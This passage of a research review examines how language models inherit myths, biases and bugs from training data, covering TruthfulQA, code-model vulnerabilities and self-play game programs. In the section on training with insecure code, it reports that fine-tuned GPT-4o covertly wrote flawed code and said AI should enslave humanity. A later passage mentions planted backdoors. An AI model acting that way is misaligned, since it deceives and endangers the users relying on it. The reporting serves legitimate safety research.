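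Evans, Chua and Lin doubt that models had used this trick, because nearly all scored higher with two options than with the longer list. But a model that guesses at random gets 50% with two options and at most 20% with one right answer and four or more wrong ones, so a model could use the trick and still score higher on the new version.

The new version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. The researchers then removed pairs until these features were almost useless for identifying true answers, which left 476 of the original 790 pairs.

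This problem is hard to avoid in a test of misconceptions, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a four-billion-parameter model that learned to choose between the answers without seeing the questions and reached 83% accuracy. Some of that accuracy probably reflects knowledge, since one can tell that "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is false without seeing a question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which reported the 83% result, recommends that models answer freely and that a second model compare their answers with a reference.

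Models may also have trained on TruthfulQA's questions. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) lists the benchmark among the sources of prompts for UltraFeedback, a popular collection of rated answers for post-training. The collection's creators removed 48 overlaps with other tests. *UltraFeedback* (2023) says they did not check most benchmarks thoroughly and advises users to do so before training.

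The choice of post-training data can change a model's TruthfulQA score considerably. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), versions of one Llama 3.1 model scored between about 47 and 61 after training on different collections of preferred and rejected answers. If any of the collections contained test questions, that could explain part of the difference.

Even a model with no post-training may have been trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some public models reproduced complete questions and reference answers after pretraining alone. Any test that has been online since 2021 is at risk of appearing in training data.

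Some of the reference answers are also disputable. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on seven. They attributed some of the disagreement to haste, reworded 43 questions, and estimated that careful readers would dispute 2–6% of the grades. A difference of a few percentage points between two strong models may therefore mean very little.

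### Several authors in one model

GPT-3's answers also depended on the persona in the prompt. With examples from a conspiracy theorist, 12.5% of its answers were true, compared with 58% for the careful professor. When asked what aspartame causes, it listed cancer, diabetes and autism under the conspiracy theorist prompt, but under the professor prompt it said the sweetener is not known to cause health problems. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so they must have contained enough information to produce the myth and the correction.

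This is what one would expect from a model that predicts text by many kinds of author:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(author type | question) × P(answer | author type, question)

Suppose that careful authors answer a question correctly 95% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. If the wording of a prompt suggests a careful author with a probability of 30%, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 42.5%. If a different prompt raises the probability of a careful author to 90%, the probability of the right answer rises to 87.5%, even though the model has learned no new facts about the subject.

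*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful sources share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful persona and use it to answer questions on subjects where it has no direct sign of who is reliable. This resembles selecting among knowledgeable sources, except that the model relies on the kind of author rather than the subject.

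They first tested whether they could predict a false answer before the model gave it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, as it read each question. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be true with a weighted F1 score, which balances both kinds of error, of about 65%. This was better than guessing, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The classifier also did better than guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so the model's strengths in particular subjects can't account for the whole result.

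They then trained two copies of Alpaca further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, one with the true answers and the other with the false ones, and tested them on the rest. They trained two more copies on ordinary question collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether practice at answering questions was enough. The last column below shows results on 83 questions about misconceptions from a different test, BigBench.

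| Further training | True answers, automatic grader | True answers, human graders | BigBench misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model can't have improved by memorising answers. It also improved on whole categories that the researchers had left out of training. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that training mostly brought out something the model had already learned.

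However, the model may simply have learned to reject whatever the question implies. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. This explanation is hard to dismiss because training on true answers raised the BigBench score by only five points, well within the margin of error of about 11. Training on false answers, however, lowered the score by 23 points, so a tendency to give false answers did carry over to BigBench.

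### An artificial world of sources

Joshi and colleagues tested where a truthful persona comes from by training small models from scratch on equations by invented sources. Every equation began with a label for its source. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition, applying the operation to 3 and 2 gave 5, while sources that used the false meaning might subtract and get 1.

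In one version of the data, some sources were right at least 80% of the time on every operation, and others at most 20%. In the other version, each source was right about some operations and wrong about others, with little overlap between sources. The researchers then tested the models on a source and an operation that had never appeared together.

When reliable sources formed a group, the models used the true meaning for a source that had been reliable elsewhere and the false meaning for one that had been unreliable. Without that group, they gave false answers even for the most reliable source, because the most similar source in the training data was wrong about that operation. The models had seen true answers to every operation in both versions, but to recognise a reliable source on a new operation, they also needed the same sources to be right about many things.

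In the version with a reliable group, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations before it answered recovered the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%. They recovered answers to an unrelated operation with at most 48% accuracy. The small model apparently worked out both answers and then used the source to choose between them.

This may explain why a model trained on ordinary text might favor the truth over an equally common, coherent false rule, if people who follow that rule also write differently. But real authors are rarely labeled, and working out the true answer may be harder than repeating the false one. Joshi and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that fact-checking websites label some claims as true or false and a model extends those labels to similar claims. Neither explanation requires the model to have a reliable idea of truth. If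 careful authors and fraudsters write in the same formal style, a model that relies on style will treat both as reliable.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

People also make systematic errors of judgement. They may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, though the two are the same. Language models show many such cognitive biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates whether these biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, which is later training on example instructions and answers.

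Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers ran each pairing three times with different random settings, which gave 12 models. Models with similar biases should share a pretrained model if the biases came from pretraining, or an instruction collection if they came from the instructions.

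Researchers measured 32 biases by giving a model pairs of prompts that differed in one misleading detail. To test anchoring, for example, they asked in one prompt how much of a budget the model would allocate, and in the other they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

To compare the two explanations, they grouped the 12 models by starting point and then by instructions. The silhouette score below compares a model's average distance to its own group, a, with its distance to the other group, b:

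s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It is near 1 for compact, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction collection | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Pretraining clearly matters more than the instructions here, but both effects are small. When the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, models in different groups were on average only about 12% farther apart than models in the same group. This is stronger evidence for ranking pretraining above the instructions than for the claim that pretraining determines a model's biases.

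The two starting models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the pretraining text. The instruction tuning trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited its influence. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had tuned all the parameters, so this limit probably doesn't explain the result.

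Some of the biases barely appeared before instruction tuning. One test measured whether the plausibility of a conclusion distorts a model's judgement of whether the argument is valid. OLMo scored 0.04 after pretraining and −0.32 after its original tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo versions still scored negative and most T5 versions still scored positive. Instruction tuning therefore brought out the bias, but its direction depended mainly on the starting model.

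The study doesn't trace any bias to particular passages, so it can't show that the models copied it from biased people. To find out, researchers would need to pretrain the same model on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

### What post-training changes

Post-training makes false answers less common. Evans, Chua and Lin found that models with only pretraining scored well below chat models that were about as good at mathematics and general knowledge. They attribute the gap to the chat models' greater tendency to answer truthfully, though leaked questions could account for some of it.

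It is less clear whether post-training corrects the underlying information or only makes the correct answer more likely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models' internal representations before and after post-training. Facts stayed in the same locations, but the way they were represented changed and some new representations appeared. The paper also identified a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the direction from one version of a model could be used to influence the truthfulness of the other.

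*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. It found that the parts of the model that retrieve the answer to a question hardly changed, while the parts that pass on an opinion stated in the prompt became stronger. A model can therefore retrieve the right answer as well as before and still be more likely to repeat a user's mistake. Raters could strengthen this tendency if they reward answers that agree with users' mistakes.

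These findings suggest that post-training often changes which answer a model gives but leaves much of the underlying information in place. The findings come from a few open models, and neither study followed individual myths through training. A more direct test would be to ask a model about the same myth in several ways before and after post-training, such as in a plain question, as an assumption in a request for advice, and as a step in a longer argument. The correction is shallow if only the answer to the plain question improves.

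A model has to recognise the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis to correct a worried patient or write a character who believes it, so removing the myth altogether would not be a good aim. Post-training is also much less effective when nothing in the training text contradicts the myth, because even a model that imitates a careful author may then give the wrong answer.

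## Bugs and insecure habits in code models

Program code is a good place to look for inherited flaws because programmers record their corrections. Most projects use version control, which stores every change, called a commit, along with the lines it replaced. When someone fixes a bug, the history contains a wrong and a right version of the same line, with the same code around it. Researchers can give a model the code that comes before the line and see which version it writes. They can also check the model's code against external standards using compilers, test suites and security scanners.

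A recorded fix is weaker evidence of a mistake than a solved chess position, because it shows only what a developer later preferred. If someone raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the old limit may have been a mistake, or the users' needs may have changed.

### Early findings

In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, even when the prompt asked for correct code, and that the gap was wider in larger models. Training a model to imitate human code would have this effect if programmers who make one mistake tend to make more.

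Codex also powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested Copilot on 89 tasks, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where a security mistake was easy to make, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary programming. They advised developers to stay vigilant and to use security tools alongside Copilot.

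Programmers are more likely to share insecure habits than typing slips. A common example is inserting whatever a user types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The program works correctly in ordinary use, so its author sees no reason to change it, and thousands of programmers can keep the same habit.

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) examines ordinary bugs confined to a single statement. Codex and similar models helped programmers avoid some of these bugs, but the models were up to twice as likely to reproduce a known bug word for word as to produce the known correct code. They may have memorised the bugs, or they may tend to make the same mistakes as programmers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which versions of the code were in the training data.

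### Testing what a model has seen

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested this exposure directly. They used 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects, and models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code. Developers had published the training data for only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard.

The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so searching it for every bug would be slow. The researchers used an existing 90-gigabyte index instead, which works like this:

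1. The index covers a 50-character piece of code at every 50th character of each file, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A hash function turns each piece into a few positions in a long row of bits, and the program switches those bits on. This structure is a Bloom filter.
2. To look up a piece, the program works out its positions and checks the bits. If any bit is off, the piece is not in the index. If all are on, the piece is probably there, although other pieces may have switched on the same bits by chance.
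3. A snippet might straddle two indexed pieces and match neither. Any run of 99 characters must contain at least one complete piece, so the researchers padded shorter bugs and fixes to 99 characters with the code on either side.

They looked up both versions of each line and sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Version found in the training data | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
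|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The training data contained the fix alone about twice as often as the bug alone. Bugs in the last group had survived more than twice as long as the average bug, which gave people more time to copy them into other projects. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an audit of The Stack v2 which found that 17% of its files were copies with a newer version available, and that about 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug. So roughly 3% of the files contain a bug already fixed in a newer version.

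The table's groups are less clear-cut than they appear. "Neither" means that the index didn't contain the line together with its surroundings, but the same faulty line may still appear in many other files, next to different code. An indexed piece can also match the padding and miss the few characters that distinguish the bug from the fix. The test would then put the pair in the "both" group even if the training data held only one version.

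False matches may be a bigger problem. The index has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a 99-character snippet contains 50 overlapping pieces to look up. If the rate applies to each lookup, about 5% of unseen snippets would wrongly count as seen. For comparison, the bug-only group is only 7% of the total. False matches would mix unseen pairs into the other groups and make the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

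### What the models wrote

The researchers tested StarCoder2 at three sizes (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) and two other small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. They gave each model the code preceding the bug and had it write five continuations at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a continuation only if it exactly matched the bug or the fix.

The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, including the one where the training data contained only the fix. They wrote the bug most often when they had seen only the bug, and least often when they had seen neither version. StarCoder2 was slightly more likely to write the fix when it had seen only the fix, but this made little or no difference to SmolLM3. Larger versions of StarCoder2 did about as badly as smaller ones.

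Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two versions, using several measures. These included the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the line and the probability of the least likely token. The table shows how often the fix scored higher on each measure.

| Version found in the training data | StarCoder2-7B, geometric mean | SmolLM3, geometric mean | StarCoder2-7B, least likely token | SmolLM3, least likely token |
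|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Neither | 57% | 56% | 76% | 79% |
| Both | 51% | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 44% | 78% | 79% |

(The table leaves out Mellum-4B because its figures contain an apparent error. Perplexity, another of the measures, is simply one divided by the geometric mean, so the two should always favour the same version, but for Mellum-4B they disagree.)

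By the geometric mean, exposure to only the bug lowered the preference for the fix by 12 or 13 points compared with exposure to neither version. Exposure to only the fix raised it by five points in one model and lowered it by two in the other. The models' output also showed that exposure to a bug hurt more than exposure to a fix helped.

In every group, the least likely token had a higher probability in the fix than in the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that the fix is better but may still produce the bug when they sample their output. I doubt that this measure is enough to support that conclusion. It considers only one token, but the chance of writing a line depends on all of them. Suppose the tokens that differ have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in the bug, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in the fix. The least likely token has a higher probability in the fix,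 0.5 compared with 0.3. But multiplying the probabilities gives 24% for the bug and 18% for the fix, so the model would write the bug more often, consistent with what it had learned.

This measure also seems to leave out many pairs. The bug and the fix share most of their tokens, so both may have the same least likely token and tie. For wrong-number bugs, the paper's Mellum-4B results cover 276 pairs when scored by the geometric mean but only 56 when scored by the least likely token. The measure also favours the fix least in the fix-only group, where it should favour it most if it reflected what a model had learned from the fixes it saw.

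### Why the bugs win

Copying explains part of the result, most clearly for bugs that consisted of a wrong number. Measured by the geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the fix in 87 of 118 such pairs when its training data contained only the fix, but in only 56 of 158 when the data contained only the bug. The rules of Java don't determine whether a time limit should be 30 or 60, so a model has little basis for choosing except what it has memorised.

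All the models favoured the fix for wrong operators, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", whichever version was in their training data, presumably because they had learned the correct pattern from many other programs. They favoured the bug for a small group of errors in operators that apply to a single value, such as a missing "not", even when only the fix was in their training data. Mellum-4B favoured the bug in 18 of these pairs and the fix in 5, but this is too small a sample to explain the result with any confidence.

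However, copying can't be the only cause, because the models also wrote the bug more often than the fix when they had seen neither. One reason may be that these bugs are natural to write. A person wrote each of them and was satisfied with it, and many must have passed tests and a colleague's review. A model that predicts what programmers usually write will often make the same mistakes in new places. The flaw is still inherited if the model learned the mistake from similar code without memorising that particular line.

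Such a benchmark also favours bugs because it includes only lines that somebody first wrote wrongly. Suppose that programmers make mistakes on 10% of easy lines and 70% of tricky ones, and that half of all lines are tricky. Seven eighths of their mistakes, and so of the benchmark, will then be tricky lines. A model that imitates these programmers perfectly would write the bug on 62.5% of the benchmark's lines, compared with 40% of lines overall, even if it had never seen any of them. The finding that models produce twice as many known bugs as fixes is therefore a poor guide to how often they write bugs in general.

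Length probably matters a little. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.8 will write a particular ten-token line 11% of the time and a twelve-token line 7% of the time. Fixes tend to be longer than bugs, often because they add a missing check. But the fix was longer in only 54% of the unseen pairs, so length can't explain much of the difference.

The models also saw only part of each program. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave them up to 2,048 tokens of the earlier lines in the same file, so the information needed to choose the fix may have been in another file. A good programmer with the same excerpt might have written the bug too. It would be useful to give programmers these excerpts and count how often they choose each version. If they choose the bug as often as the models do, the benchmark is selecting hard lines, but if they choose it much less often, the models have a weakness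 that programmers don't share.

The four groups also contain different bugs, so comparing them can't prove that exposure caused the difference. A bug that survives 14,000 commits is probably hard to notice, and a model might write it often for that reason alone. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same code, except that one gets the buggy files and the other gets the repaired versions.

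### How much of the evidence is causal

Such experiments are uncommon. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of generated code and training data, and found that 67 reported a link between a problem in the training data and a problem in the output. He, Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of these papers establish a cause, but they say few studies change one property of the data while keeping the model and its use the same. Many of the others audit a public collection of code, compare models that differ in several ways, or offer the researchers' own interpretation.

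The most direct evidence comes from removing faulty code from the training data and training again. In one comparison that He and colleagues describe, removing code with syntax errors reduced the share of invalid outputs from 7.13% to 6.68%, or by about a sixteenth. Most of the invalid outputs therefore had another cause or came from faults that the filter missed. In a more tightly controlled experiment, researchers removed code that failed to compile and kept the model's design, the amount of training text and the other settings unchanged. The model trained on the remaining code wrote correct programs more often.

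Ten of the papers link vulnerable training code to vulnerable output. One audit of a training collection found 19,944 files whose newer versions fix known vulnerabilities. This shows that models can learn from insecure code, but not how often they repeat it. The review's clearest causal result on security comes from a planted backdoor, which shows what deliberate poisoning can do but is weaker evidence about accidental mistakes.

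Some code in the training data worked when programmers wrote it but no longer does. Python 2 included a module called urllib2 for fetching web pages, and Python 3 removed it. A model that learned from old programs may still use the module, and its code will then fail in Python 3. These errors are easier to fix than most bugs because a program can search the training data for the names of discontinued functions.

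### One example in the prompt

A model can also encounter insecure code in use, for example when a programmer asks for help with an old project. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security research on code models, includes an experiment on whether such code makes a model's own output less secure. The researchers took 200 vulnerable functions that had repaired versions, mostly short ones in C and C++. They showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, either the vulnerable or the repaired version and asked for new code.

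The vulnerable examples raised the rate of vulnerabilities by only 1.0–5.5%, which was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that modern models resist copying vulnerabilities from a single example. But the models already reproduced vulnerabilities about 45% of the time, and showing them the repaired version didn't help. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, were among the most common vulnerabilities.

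The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 200 functions in each condition and a rate near 45%, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points. The counts are also less balanced than Wu and colleagues suggest. On average, each model produced 47.8 vulnerabilities that appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 that appeared only after the repaired one. If both counts refer to the same 200 functions, the difference is about eight percentage points, which is more than the reported increase.

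Even so, a weak effect from one example is to be expected, because a prompt only shifts which kind of author the model imitates, as with GPT-3's personas. Suppose a model has learned from two kinds of programmer, careful ones who leave a vulnerability in 40% of such functions and careless ones who do so in 60%. Before the model sees any code, it treats the two as equally likely. One vulnerable function raises the probability of a careless programmer to 60%, and the model then writes a vulnerability 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52% of the time. After one secure function, the figure is 48%, only four points lower.

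Ten vulnerable functions in a row would make the model almost certain that the programmer is careless, and its rate of vulnerable code would rise to nearly 60%. The rate couldn't go higher, because the model in this example hasn't learned of any programmer who does worse. Training can raise it further by changing the model's parameters. Many small adjustments add up and affect how the model responds to every later prompt. Training on enough bad code could teach the model a third kind of programmer, who leaves a vulnerability every time.

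This may also explain why the result differs from the finding that Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Codex had mainly learned to continue code in its existing style. The newer models had been post-trained to respond to requests, which probably gave them a stronger default style that one example does little to change.

### Training on insecure code

Further training on insecure code can change more than the code a model writes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

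On eight questions the researchers selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which better indicates how widespread the change was. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but had users request it for a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed almost none of the hostile behaviour, so the vulnerabilities alone can't have caused it. The new requests changed what the code implied about the assistant, which was now helping a teacher rather than secretly harming a user who trusted it.

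A plausible explanation is that the training made the model more likely to imitate a malicious kind of author. Pretraining text contains many characters who deceive people, and most of them do more than sabotage programs. If the easiest way to predict the insecure answers is to imitate such a character, the model also picks up the character's other habits. Joshi and colleagues' truthful persona works the same way, except that the trait that spreads is desirable.

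Later research supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activations before and after harmful training. They found a pattern that was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give hostile answers, and suppressing it made the retrained model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effects of the harmful training.

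Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that different kinds of harmful training changed a model's activations in a similar direction. Removing the direction found in one retrained model also reduced hostile answers in models trained on other harmful data. This suggests that many kinds of bad examples can bring out a general trait that isn't specific to code. The finding doesn't explain why training on insecure code strengthens this trait instead of only teaching the model to write insecure code.

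Wu and colleagues tested the effect in the opposite direction. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on public internet comments, which contained no code, and then had them solve short programming problems. Compared with the original models' code, security problems rose by 16% after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. The programs worked at least as well as before.

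Part of this increase probably has nothing to do with a malicious persona, since harmless comments produced almost half of it. Training on unrelated text may have weakened what the models had learned about secure programming. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had specialised in code, changed much less than Llama. The researchers also measured insecurity only roughly, by counting warnings from two automatic checkers, one of which looks mainly for general programming faults. But the toxic and harmless comments came from the same source and were similar in length, so the difference between their effects is harder to dismiss. Models can therefore write insecure code more often even when no new insecure programs are added to their training data.

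## Learning from results or ratings in place of examples

One way to keep a model from learning the mistakes in its examples is to train it without examples. In a game, a program can play against itself and learn from the results, a method called self-play. The training data contains no human moves, so the program can't copy human mistakes from it. The program may still make some of the same mistakes for other reasons, or new ones that no person would make.

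Backgammon gave an early chance to compare the two methods, because Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a strong program of each kind.

### Two backgammon programs

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. An opponent who lands on a lone checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

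Tesauro's first program, Neurogammon, learned from 400 games in which he had played both sides. He explains the method in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. The network receives two positions that he could have moved to, and learns to predict which he preferred. Each of its two matching halves scores one position, so the network can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tesauro (1989) reports in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that the program won all five of its matches there.

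Early networks of this type won 64% of their games against Gammontool, a commercial program, but only about 42% against Tesauro. In theory, a network that learned his most common choice in each kind of position could have avoided his careless slips and played better than he did. But in the largest and hardest group of positions, the network chose the same move as Tesauro only 65% of the time, so it had probably not learned his play well enough to do this.

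Some of the errors in this line of programs did not come from his play. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes an earlier network that piled too many checkers on certain points. One of its inputs switched on both when a move captured a new point and when it changed the number of checkers on a point already held. Capturing a point is often excellent, so the network also gave credit for pointless stacking. The error disappeared when Tesauro and Sejnowski gave each case its own input.

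Tesauro's second program, TD-Gammon, started with random parameters and learned as follows:

1. For each roll, the network estimates the outcome of every legal move, and the program plays the best one for the side to move.
2. After the move, the training procedure compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the parameters to bring the old estimate closer to the new one.
3. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

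The formula for each adjustment of the parameters w is

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k

where Y_t is the estimate at step t, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇Y_k is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the estimate at step k. The sum runs over all the steps so far. With λ at 0.7, the value Tesauro used, the position one step earlier gets 70% as much correction and the one before that 49%. If a move looks good but usually leads to trouble, the trouble lowers the estimates of the positions that came before it.

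*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* has the fairest comparison, because Tesauro gave a self-play network and an expert-trained network the same plain description of the board. The other two programs in the table also received hand-made features, such as measures of expert concepts. For scale, he estimates that human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool and experts about 75%.

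| Program | Hand-made features | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-trained network | No | 59.4% |
| Self-play network | No | 66.2% |
| Neurogammon | Yes | 65% |
| Larger self-play network | Yes | 73% |

The self-play network also beat the expert-trained one directly, by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Self-play with added features produced the program that became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. By then the program also looked ahead before moving, so self-play alone does not explain its lead over Neurogammon.

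Even the networks in the first two rows differ in more than whether their training data contained human errors. The expert-trained network learned from about 15,000 positions, while the self-play network learned from up to 200,000 games, or at least 10 million positions at 50 or more moves per game. The expert-trained network might have played as well if it had seen as many human moves.

Tesauro suggests another reason for the gap. The expert-trained networks had learned to play for long blocking battles, as good players do, but couldn't accurately evaluate the resulting positions. The self-play networks tended to run and hit instead, and they could handle the games that followed. If he is right, the expert-trained networks lost some games by copying moves that work only for a stronger player.

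### The slotting habit

The best-known disagreement between TD-Gammon and human experts was over how to play the 1 in the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. A player can slot, moving a single checker to the valuable 5 point and hoping to cover it next turn, or split the two checkers at the far end of the board, which is safer.

Robertie (2006) writes in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* that players had split with these rolls for at least a century and a half, until a new generation in the 1960s and 1970s began to slot and won. By the end of the 1970s, one could play a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with them. A program trained on games from that period would have learned to slot with all three.

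TD-Gammon rated splitting above slotting. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices many times with different dice rolls, a procedure called a rollout, and splitting did better. A few leading players tried splitting and won tournaments. In 1995, Tesauro wrote that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

Some experts weren't convinced, because the programs played back games badly and slotting leads to more of them. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit. The programs' rollouts may therefore have undervalued the slot. Woolsey (1995) warned of this in *Opening Rolls* and rated the two plays about equal for 2-1.

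Robertie reports that as later programs got better at back games, the slot's value rose for all three rolls, and it became the better play for 2-1. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* gives the results from GNU Backgammon, a strong free program, as of early 2006. The figures are average points won per game, without doubling the stakes.

| Opening roll | Slot | Split | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
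| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

On these figures, the experts of the 1980s were wrong about two rolls out of three. Those who then gave up the slot for 2-1 had picked up a new mistake from a program. (Robertie calls the slot clearly wrong for 4-1 and nearly as good as the split for 5-1, but here the margins are the same.)

The margins also help explain how a whole community could hold a mistaken belief for decades. The result of a single game varies by about 1.4 points either way, so a player would need roughly 200,000 games with each play to reliably notice a difference of 0.0087. Learning from results therefore corrects small mistakes far more slowly than large ones.

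TD-Gammon had systematic errors of its own. Tesauro notes that its estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, far more than the usual difference between two good moves. It still chose well because the positions it compared were so alike that the error was nearly the same for each and cancelled out. The error doesn't cancel when a player decides whether to accept a double of the stakes, because that decision depends on the estimate itself. *The neural net backgammon programs*, a web page that draws on Woolsey's analysis, reports that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated the risk of a double-value loss.

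### AlphaGo Zero

Go has no dice and far too many positions to search exhaustively. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the game from self-play. For any position, its network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first suggestions. Training then minimises

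l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the estimate with the actual winner, z, and the last keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss used in imitation training, where π is the share of the search that went to each move. AlphaGo Zero therefore does learn by imitation, but it imitates its own search. Each round of training brings the network closer to what the search found, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

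For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set from the same collection, a record at the time. It also predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play network did. But the self-play program, which started from random moves, was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. Similarly, Maia predicts human chess moves better than the chess engines do but plays worse than they do.

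Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero had learned a strategy different in kind from human play, but it also rediscovered corner sequences common in professional games. It later preferred variations that professionals didn't know. Ten hours into training, it favoured a weak corner move that it later dropped.

The comparison doesn't show how much the human players' mistakes limited the human-trained network. The self-play network learned from 4.9 million games and from move choices that a search had improved, while the human-trained network could copy only the moves people had played. Researchers could separate the effect of the improved moves from the effect of the positions by running the same search on positions from human games and training a network on the moves it recommended.

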